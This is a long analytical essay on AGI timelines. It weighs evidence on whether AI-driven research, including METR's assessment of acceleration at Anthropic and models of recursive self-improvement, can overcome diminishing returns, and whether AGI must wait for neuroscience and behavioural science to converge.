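Naam goes further and argues that the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Using data that Google and OpenAI published about their own researchers, Naam estimates that AI completes 80% of tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected a gap, perhaps up to tenfold, because specialists are much faster than the generally skilled programmers it times. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing.

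OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own, which can be used to check whether progress on real work is slowing.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each column gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are very rough because each column has only two data points and the 80% horizon is far outside their range. They suggest that agents have become much more likely to succeed at long tasks but remain unreliable at short ones. Progress therefore looks rapid if occasional success is enough, but close to the plateau that the asymptotic argument predicts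 if the work must be dependable.

OpenAI warns that its staff may also have given the agents different work as the models improved. If researchers hand over harder problems once the agents can solve the easy ones, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The rate also depends heavily on the type of work. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

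## Whether AI that does AI research can offset diminishing returns

The main reply to the asymptotic argument is that better AI can do more research. Even if each advance takes more work than the one before, progress slows only if the work required grows faster than the capacity to do it. At Anthropic, AI assistance seems to account for most of a recent doubling in the pace of progress. Nobody knows how long this effect can keep growing, and progress could still plateau even if AI greatly accelerates its own development.

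"Recursive self-improvement" is the feedback in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to cases where people still do nearly all the work.

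### How quickly research gets harder

The research organisation Forethought reduces the question to one number, usually written r: when cumulative research doubles, how many times does AI's output double? Output here means efficiency, or how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Cumulative research includes all the effort so far, and 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do. If efficiency Q and cumulative research W both start at 1, then

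Q = W^r

To double efficiency (Q), researchers must multiply cumulative research (W) by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. If r is 0.7, that is about 2.7 times as much.

Now suppose AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency makes research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. The table shows the case where the first doubling takes a year.

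| r | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 14.5 years | 53.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 15% shorter | 2.8 months | 5.4 years |

If r is 1.3, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings in the first 6.8 years. That can't happen, so the formula must stop applying at some point.

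With r at 0.7, diminishing returns outweigh the feedback from AI research, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress is still much faster than it would be if the speed of research stayed constant, in which case ten doublings would take about 11,800 years. AI that does AI research can therefore bring AGI much closer even if r is below 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue from past improvements in algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The estimates behind such arguments are rough because nobody has good records of how much research went into those improvements. For example, academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

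The formula also assumes that r never changes. If efficiency had a ceiling, r would fall toward zero as AI approached it, so a high r today doesn't rule out a ceiling.

### Bottlenecks in automated research

The simple model leaves out most of what AI research needs besides researchers. Testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power, so a company with a thousand times as many ideas can't test them all on the same chips. Training a new model from scratch takes months, even if AI designs it quickly. Eth and Davidson examine both bottlenecks and conclude that developers might find ways around them. Shortages of chips and electricity would make that harder.

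Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. This effect can reverse the model's conclusion. If r is 1.3 but doubling AI labour makes research only 62% faster, each doubling of efficiency takes about 5% longer than the last, instead of 15% less time.

Tasks that AI can't yet do may limit how much it speeds up research. If researchers spent half their time coding and half choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and needed both kinds of work in fixed proportion, AI that made coding instantaneous would only double their output.

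Anthropic's code output had grown eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, and Kwa analysed the implications in a July note for METR (2026). If better coding is a poor substitute for other research work, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster, and each extra piece of code is worth little. If it is a good substitute, a smaller speedup could explain the same output, and the extra code would be worth more. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The amount of code alone is not enough to determine how much faster the research is going.

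Making AI more efficient is different from making it more capable. Ord points out that the usual models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. These models may understate the effect of automation, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But they may overstate it for tasks that can't be scored automatically, where today's methods might fail even with unlimited computing power.

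### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

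On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic has therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

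METR reasoned that diminishing returns would normally prevent such an acceleration unless some input to research grew remarkably fast. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Anthropic used more computation each year, but such steady growth had already produced the earlier, slower progress.

METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic is now progressing at twice its earlier rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

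The timing fits METR's explanation, because progress sped up around the time Anthropic's Claude models became able to write code on their own for hours. In early 2026, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, still under human supervision. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. One researcher said colleagues had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at a time and seeing which worked.

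### How firm the estimate is

METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on which models it includes. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it adds newer, unreleased models. When METR includes models from all developers, its estimate falls to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic was catching up with its competitors or tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than they did. Across METR's alternative analyses, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

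Ord has suggested another reason for a lower figure, which is that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run that may have produced a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for such a jump, Ord also gets about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were only the public part of METR's evidence and not the main reason for its conclusion.

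Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

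Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can partly check the acceleration against public benchmark scores. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced by it. Outsiders have no comparable way to check the 80% that METR credits to AI.

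The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. METR also says its estimate may be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much AI's practical effects were growing.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would stop progress within the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in its current view. A 12-month outlook also can't rule out a slowdown lasting decades.

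The result has already changed some forecasts. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and he called the report a big update toward superintelligence within one to two years. Anthropic's own warning threshold is two years of progress in one. Its August risk report estimated the acceleration at less than twofold, but METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic has since said in a securities filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

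### Employees' estimates of their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the benchmarks measure. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had estimated for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considers Anthropic's polls of its staff about productivity very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Earlier surveys had similar problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic what question it had put to its staff and how long they had spent answering. In May, METR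 (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of another Anthropic survey, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Even if the 12-fold gain is real, progress could be only twice as fast, because someone who finishes a task in a twelfth of the time may then have to wait for chips, a training run or a colleague's decision. Anthropic also finished training its newest internal models only between July and October, so they can't have contributed to most of the year's progress.

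### Growth that accelerates before it levels off

A doubled pace of progress isn't evidence that r is above 1. The formula for r assumes that AI already does all the research, but while people are still handing research over to AI, the total amount of research can grow quickly even if r is low. This source of acceleration runs out once AI does nearly all the research.

Ord describes how such a handover might go. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, it shortens the generation time, which is the time an improvement in AI takes to produce the next one, and progress becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and progress levels off. Anthropic's recent acceleration could belong to the stage in which AI is taking over, long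 before any plateau.

Progress can't become infinitely fast unless the generation time shrinks to zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings after four years. In reality, building new chips or training a new model takes time. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency, as in the table for r, but never takes less than three months. With r at 1.3, the doublings would reach this minimum after the ninth and then continue at four a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

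Ord thinks growth will probably reach a ceiling eventually, whether because of the neural network design, gaps in the training data or flaws in the starting AI.

### Crossing the AGI threshold before the ceiling

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives AI a fixed ceiling and calculates how feedback changes the date at which it crosses an AGI threshold below that ceiling. The model compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research, using a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

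R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. Each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation when R is above 1, and to a smaller one when R is below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 6, χ starts at one half and σ starts at 2, so R starts at 1.5.

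In Burtsev's model, AI ability starts at 0 and has a ceiling of 1, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Research gets harder as AI nears the ceiling, with σ rising from 2 at the start to 4 at AGI and 10 at superintelligence, and then increasing without limit. R must therefore eventually fall below 1, no matter how strong the feedback is. Burtsev set the speed of research so that AI would reach AGI in 24 years without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys.

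| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The ceiling is the same in every row. Without feedback, progress follows the curve that the asymptotic argument describes. With strong feedback, AI still levels off at that ceiling but reaches AGI in under five years.

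Even modest feedback can have a large effect. When a is 3, R is above 1 only while AI is between about 11% and 30% of the way to the ceiling, yet AGI arrives 11 years earlier. When a is 0.5, R never reaches 1, but AGI still arrives more than two years earlier.

Feedback matters most for thresholds near the ceiling. In the model without feedback, AI takes 2,376 years to get 99% of the way to the ceiling. With feedback (a = 15), it takes less than six years. So if AI could do most of its own research, a ceiling only slightly above AGI would be weak evidence that AGI will arrive late.

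Burtsev presents these dates as illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured the parameter *a* or the rate at which research gets harder, and the placement of AGI halfway to the ceiling is arbitrary. Burtsev first assumes that developers can build data centres as fast as better software requires them. In another scenario, developers have only three-quarters of the computing power AGI requires when the software would otherwise be ready, which delays both AGI and superintelligence.

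In this model, rapid progress is also poor evidence of self-amplifying feedback. More money, staff and computing power speed up research without changing R, so a company can progress quickly while R is below 1. R can also rise slightly above 1 without obvious acceleration at first. To tell whether R is above 1, researchers would have to measure, over several generations of models, how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, but METR's study covers one year at one company.

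Companies also learn from one another. Suppose three similar companies each have an R of 0.6 from their own improvements. If each also gains 0.3 from each of the other two, the combined R is 1.2, and improvements amplify across the industry even though no company could sustain this alone. Anthropic withholds details of its research to try to limit this kind of transfer.

If the ceiling is below AGI, using AI for AI research only brings progress to the ceiling sooner, unless AI also helps researchers find a new method that raises the ceiling. Burtsev notes that such a breakthrough would create new room for progress and could start another period of self-amplifying growth. But AI may be better at improving existing methods, where a benchmark quickly shows whether a change worked, than at finding a new one. It could also become excellent at AI research and still lack other abilities that AGI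 requires, such as continual learning.

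## Whether AGI must wait for neuroscience and behavioural science

People keep learning throughout their lives, and from far less experience than current AI needs. The companion to the asymptotic argument holds that machines will lack such abilities until neuroscience and behavioural science have joined into one account of how minds work. Neuroscience studies the nervous system, and behavioural science studies what people and animals do. Set out as premises, the argument is:

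1. General intelligence requires abilities that current AI lacks.
2. Those abilities depend on principles that brains use.
3. Researchers can discover the principles only by connecting neural mechanisms to behaviour.
4. Neuroscience and behavioural science are decades away from making that connection.

The argument needs all four premises to hold, so someone who is 80% confident in each, assuming the earlier ones, should be only 41% confident in all of them. In late 2026 there is good evidence that AI still lacks some human abilities and that neuroscience and behavioural science are far from a joint account. There is much less evidence that machines must get those abilities from the brain, and AI has already gained several important ones with little help from brain research.

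### Learning from little experience

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. The computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri and Stanford's James McClelland estimate that developers train current AI on about 100,000 times as much text as a person encounters in a lifetime, according to Science and Culture's *What Makes a Mind?* (2026). Someone who heard or read 20,000 words a day for 20 years would encounter about 150 million words, and 100,000 times that is 15 trillion. At the same rate, a five-year-old would have heard fewer than 40 million words, yet can already hold a conversation. Suri and McClelland acknowledge that how people learn so efficiently "remains a mystery".

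Driving shows a similar difference. A writer for Transformer learned enough to pass a driving test in about 50 supervised hours, which would be 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving model has covered billions of miles in simulation and more than 200 million on real roads, which alone is over 130,000 times the writer's distance.

These ratios exaggerate the gap, because a learner driver has already spent years seeing, moving and judging distances. Evolution also gives people a head start. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, points out that the genome specifies brain areas and an overall pattern of connections. Neural networks usually start from random weights, so training has to supply some of the structure that people inherit. It is fairer to compare how much experience a trained model and an adult each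 need to master something new to both.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 makes roughly this comparison, using turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its full memory, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. An earlier record-holder, Claude Opus 4.8, had scored about 1.5%, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize.

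Astra also built explicit models of the games. In a set-up where it could run code, it began one maze game by writing a program to find routes. It then wrote others to handle combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

A model that needed an enormous amount of training can now learn a new game from less experience than a typical person does. But requiring so much training data is still a problem for skills that leave few records. For example, a developer can't collect thousands of lifetimes' experience of running one particular family business, so they would have to hope that more general training carries over.

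### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same model with different kinds of memory. A program called a harness shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other harness, OpenAI's system also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows the scores for different amounts of reasoning.

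| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the maximum setting, keeping the reasoning raises the score by 36 points. The 99.9% run, which kept the reasoning, also cost less than the 62.7% run (about $19,000 versus $26,000), presumably because the model could reuse earlier work.

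Astra could therefore solve nearly all the games, but in the standard harness it lacked a good enough record of its own thinking. OpenAI supplied that record with software, without needing a new theory of human memory. This is evidence against the premise that missing abilities must come from brain research, at least for memory over the length of a game.

The result has limits. Astra's weights don't change as it plays, so anything it learns is lost if the stored record is deleted. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

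### Continual learning, consistency and physical skill

Zador and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot learn from experience once they are in use. A doctor improves with every patient, but an image classifier trained at one hospital may do worse at another with different scanners, and can't correct itself. To work around this, developers can let a model look things up, but the model itself doesn't change. They can keep millions of tokens in its context, but only until the session ends. They can also train it further on new material, but this tends to damage what it learned earlier.

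This damage reflects the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which a network that changes enough to learn something new may overwrite something old. Brains seem to avoid it by using two linked systems. The hippocampus stores individual episodes after one or a few exposures, while the neocortex learns slowly from many episodes. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent episodes and gradually transfers them to the cortex. Zador and colleagues want AI to have several memory systems that likewise work at different speeds.

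Whether AGI needs such a design depends on how well stored records can replace it. A model with complete, well-organised records of a year's work might do a job as well as someone who had learned it, and nobody could distinguish the two by testing their performance. In ARC-AGI-3, better records can help enormously within a single game. Over months, though, the records could become too long to read in full, and the model would have to select the relevant parts. Continual learning is therefore the best remaining example of an ability that AI lacks.

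Consistency is a problem too. As Zador and colleagues observe, people who have never done any plumbing know they haven't, but a language model may confidently invent an answer on an unfamiliar subject. Astra's results with the standard harness varied by 45 points depending on the effort setting, and a little reasoning produced worse results than none. When its reasoning was kept, the range shrank to about three points, so better memory made the model more consistent as well as more capable. But OpenAI's own agents still fail at many short research tasks, which suggests that memory is not the only problem.

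The widest gap may be in physical skill. In May 2026, Zador and colleagues wrote that no existing system could crack an egg, separate the yolk from the white and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. This matters for definitions of AGI that include physical work, but not for Legg's minimal AGI.

They also regard AI's energy use as a fundamental weakness. Training a leading model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for about 285,000 years. But developers train a model once and can then run many copies, so the training energy per task can be low. High energy use limits who can build AI and where they can use it more than it limits what AI can do.

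### Marr's three levels of analysis

Even if AI still lacks some human abilities, the convergence argument has to show that only a joint science could supply them. Its best support comes from a dispute about how to explain what brains do. The vision scientist David Marr proposed explaining any information-processing system at three levels:

- **Computation:** what problem the system solves, and why.
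- **Algorithm:** what steps it follows.
- **Implementation:** what physical parts carry out those steps.

For addition, the problem is to find a total, one algorithm is to add column by column and carry, and the physical parts may be abacus beads or transistors. Someone who studied only the beads would learn little about arithmetic. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying a bird's flight through feathers alone.

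*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) used Marr's levels to criticise research that examines neurons before anyone has properly analysed the behaviour in question. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can contribute to several behaviours, so researchers can rarely tell what a circuit is for from neural data alone. Biologists know the genome, the cell types and every neural connection of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but they do not fully understand how these produce its behaviour.

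Mirror neurons are another example. These cells in a monkey's brain fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do the same. Some researchers concluded that the cells let the monkey understand the other's intention, but this was an interpretation, because the experiments didn't independently test whether the monkey understood anything.

This argument is a good reason to connect neurons to behaviour if the goal is to explain a brain, but a weaker reason to think engineers need the connection. Krakauer and colleagues think that careful behavioural experiments are the best way to discover the algorithms behind behaviour, and that most neural work should come afterwards. If so, AI developers could take algorithms from psychology without waiting for neuroscience. If different circuits can produce the same behaviour, a machine may not need the brain's circuits.

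### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers already understood completely, a simulated chip from an early Atari games console. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They knew how all 3,510 transistors were connected and could record the state of every one at any moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a human brain.

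An algorithm sorted some of the transistors in the wiring diagram into several "types" by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The algorithm's types matched real differences in use, such as storing information, but they didn't explain how the processor works.

Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to particular brain areas. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 affected only some of the games. A researcher could therefore mistake one of these for a "Donkey Kong transistor", although they perform simple functions, such as helping to add binary numbers, and have no special connection with any game.

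The methods found patterns in the data but did not recover the chip's organisation as an engineer would describe it. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data alone may not enable neuroscientists to understand the brain, which should be harder to analyse because it has hundreds of types of neuron and its parts behave partly at random.

The experiment supports the view that neural data are not enough, but it also shows that people can reproduce a system that these methods cannot explain. The simulated chip ran its games because the wiring map was complete and the people who built the simulator knew what each transistor did with its inputs. A sufficiently exact copy of a brain might likewise be intelligent before anyone had a theory of its behaviour. Nobody can make such a copy yet, because scientists lack techniques for measuring how each neuron in a wiring map responds to its inputs.

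### Proposals for brain-inspired AI

The best-known advocates of brain-inspired AI make a weaker claim than the convergence argument. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis and three colleagues argued that brain research can suggest new algorithms and can give developers more confidence in an existing one if the brain turns out to use something similar. They treated resemblance to the brain as a useful guide for engineers but did not require it.

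*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and flies, and work up to rodents and primates. The idea draws on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described abstract thought as a recent trick that depends on much older skills of perception and movement. If he is right, most of the work toward human-level AI lies in matching animals.

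AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order. Models have solved famous problems in mathematics while robots still struggle with kitchen tasks, so at least some abstract reasoning can come before animal-like skills. A defender of Moravec's idea could reply that the models learned their reasoning from text written by people with bodies, but learning from text would still be a way for machines to acquire it.

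The 2026 workshop report includes a schedule for brain-inspired research. The table gives some of its goals.

| Period | Models of brains | Learning in AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | A coarse model of a mouse brain | Several memory systems working at different speeds |
| 5 to 10 years | A model of a primate brain | Systems that keep track of their own uncertainty |
| 10 to 20 years | A working model of the human brain and peripheral nerves | Agents that accumulate knowledge for years without losing it |

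On this schedule, researchers can start testing new memory designs long before they have a working model of the human brain. Zador and colleagues regard the principles behind such designs as well established, and several already exist in early engineering versions. AGI could therefore need ideas from the brain without waiting for a complete science of the mind. The report does not settle how long current methods will keep working, and mentions three years and 15 years as possibilities.

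### How far the two sciences have joined

The premise that a joint science is far off has better support. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses (connections between neurons). Early simulations based on the map have produced plausible patterns of movement. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with recordings from tens of thousands of its neurons. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly's, and a human brain has about 86 billion, more than 1,200 times as many as a mouse's.

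*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published by Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues in 2025, describes a model of human behaviour called Centaur. Centaur is one of Meta's Llama language models, trained further on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. It usually predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the models psychologists had built for particular experiments.

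Critics objected that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people typically recall about seven. In Marr's terms, Centaur may often make the same choices as people without using the same algorithm. Centaur also reverses the order that the convergence argument assumes, because a language model built without a theory of the mind became a tool for studying the mind.

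Neuroscientists are similarly divided over whether large models that predict brain activity will help them understand how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

Researchers disagree about where a joint science should start. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki wants to begin with the brain and derive psychological concepts from it. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) reject this programme in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*. Krakauer and colleagues emphasise natural behaviour. In *But What Behavior?*, Froemke (2026) replies that humans and rodents adapt to so many environments that they may have no definable natural behaviour, and suggests focusing on what helps an animal survive and reproduce. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, most psychologists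 probably found the message that neuroscience needs behaviour obvious, while neuroscientists immediately began to debate it.

Krakauer doubts that the two fields will ever merge completely. In *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, an interview with the podcast host Rutt, he explained that a simple diagram can account for the knee-jerk reflex. When a muscle stretches, sensory fibres send signals to the spinal cord, where motor neurons make the muscle contract. Krakauer doesn't expect a similar diagram to explain how someone understands the word "justice". He thinks some behaviour will always need explanations at the level of psychology.

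If AGI required a complete union and the union never came, AGI would be impossible, not merely decades away. Anyone who uses the convergence argument to predict a date must therefore mean a partial union, and would have to specify how much is enough.

AI and neuroscience also exchange fewer ideas than their common history suggests. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra uses citations to trace the connection and finds it growing but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. One reply, listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page, is that citations may understate neuroscience's influence because researchers who moved between the fields carried ideas with them.

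David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist with an academic appointment at Stanford, is one of the people who made that move, and has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. The introduction to his interview in The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still produce insights useful to AI in the long term. If AI does speed up neuroscience, a joint science could arrive sooner than the field's past pace suggests.

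### The bitter lesson

The history of AI is the main evidence against the claim that developers need a science of the mind. The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew on that history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. Sutton recommended building systems that can make discoveries, instead of building in what people have already discovered.

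Sutton's bitter lesson applies better to the contents of a mind than to the way it learns. Neural networks are a general method, and their inventors took the idea from neurons. A learning rule copied from the cortex could also be the kind of method Sutton favours. The lesson is therefore a reason not to wait for a detailed account of human thought, but it doesn't make brain research useless.

Sutton's own work is a good example of how the fields have influenced each other. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning, in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions. Its error signal is

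δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward just received, V is the future reward the system expected before its last step, and V′ is what it expects now. The factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means things are going better than expected, so the system becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine neurons signal much the same quantity.

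Zador and colleagues credit research on animals with inspiring reinforcement learning, and the study of behaviour did contribute. But the algorithm came before the discovery about dopamine and helped explain it. AI researchers therefore did not have to wait for one of the most successful connections between a neural mechanism and behaviour.

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, owes even less to the brain. The 2022 paper describes its attention mechanism as only loosely inspired by attention in the brain. Duarte's article in The Transmitter likewise concludes that the design of the systems behind AI's recent achievements owes surprisingly little to neuroscience.

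In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, Mounk points out that if developers had waited to understand the brain, they would still be unable to build even an early version of ChatGPT. Wright, the guest, compares training a language model to evolution as much as to learning. Evolution is a strong counterexample to the claim that intelligence can't be created without first being understood, since it produced human intelligence without any understanding. It took hundreds of millions of years, so the comparison doesn't show that a blind search will be quick, but training algorithms can adjust a network far faster than natural selection can change a species.

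### The comparison with flight

People who think AI can ignore the brain often point to aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* replies that the Wright brothers studied birds closely before they built an aeroplane, and that aeronautical engineers aren't trying to match birds, whereas a major goal of AI is to match or exceed human intelligence.

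The first reply shows that nature can give an inventor useful ideas. But the Wrights did not need a joint theory of a bird's nerves and behaviour, so a little biology may be enough. The second reply is stronger if the definition of AGI includes every human ability. Just as aircraft still can't land on a twig, AI could surpass people at most tasks but lack some ability that only a brain-like design provides.

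The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that artificial networks can use a far wider range of mathematical operations than biological ones can. It also predicts that better hardware will keep AI improving while neuroscience advances slowly.

### What AI might still need from the brain

Some researchers think AI needs one specific thing from the brain. Adam Marblestone, who formerly worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, believes it needs the brain's reward functions, the built-in signals that determine what a learner finds good or bad. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* links these functions to people's ability to learn so much from so little, and raises the question of how genes can encode a reward for something abstract.

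In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a part that supplies innate drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. On this view, developers of brain-like AGI would need the learning algorithm and some workable set of drives. They would not need to explain everything an adult brain has learned, just as the developers of a language model don't need to understand each of its weights.

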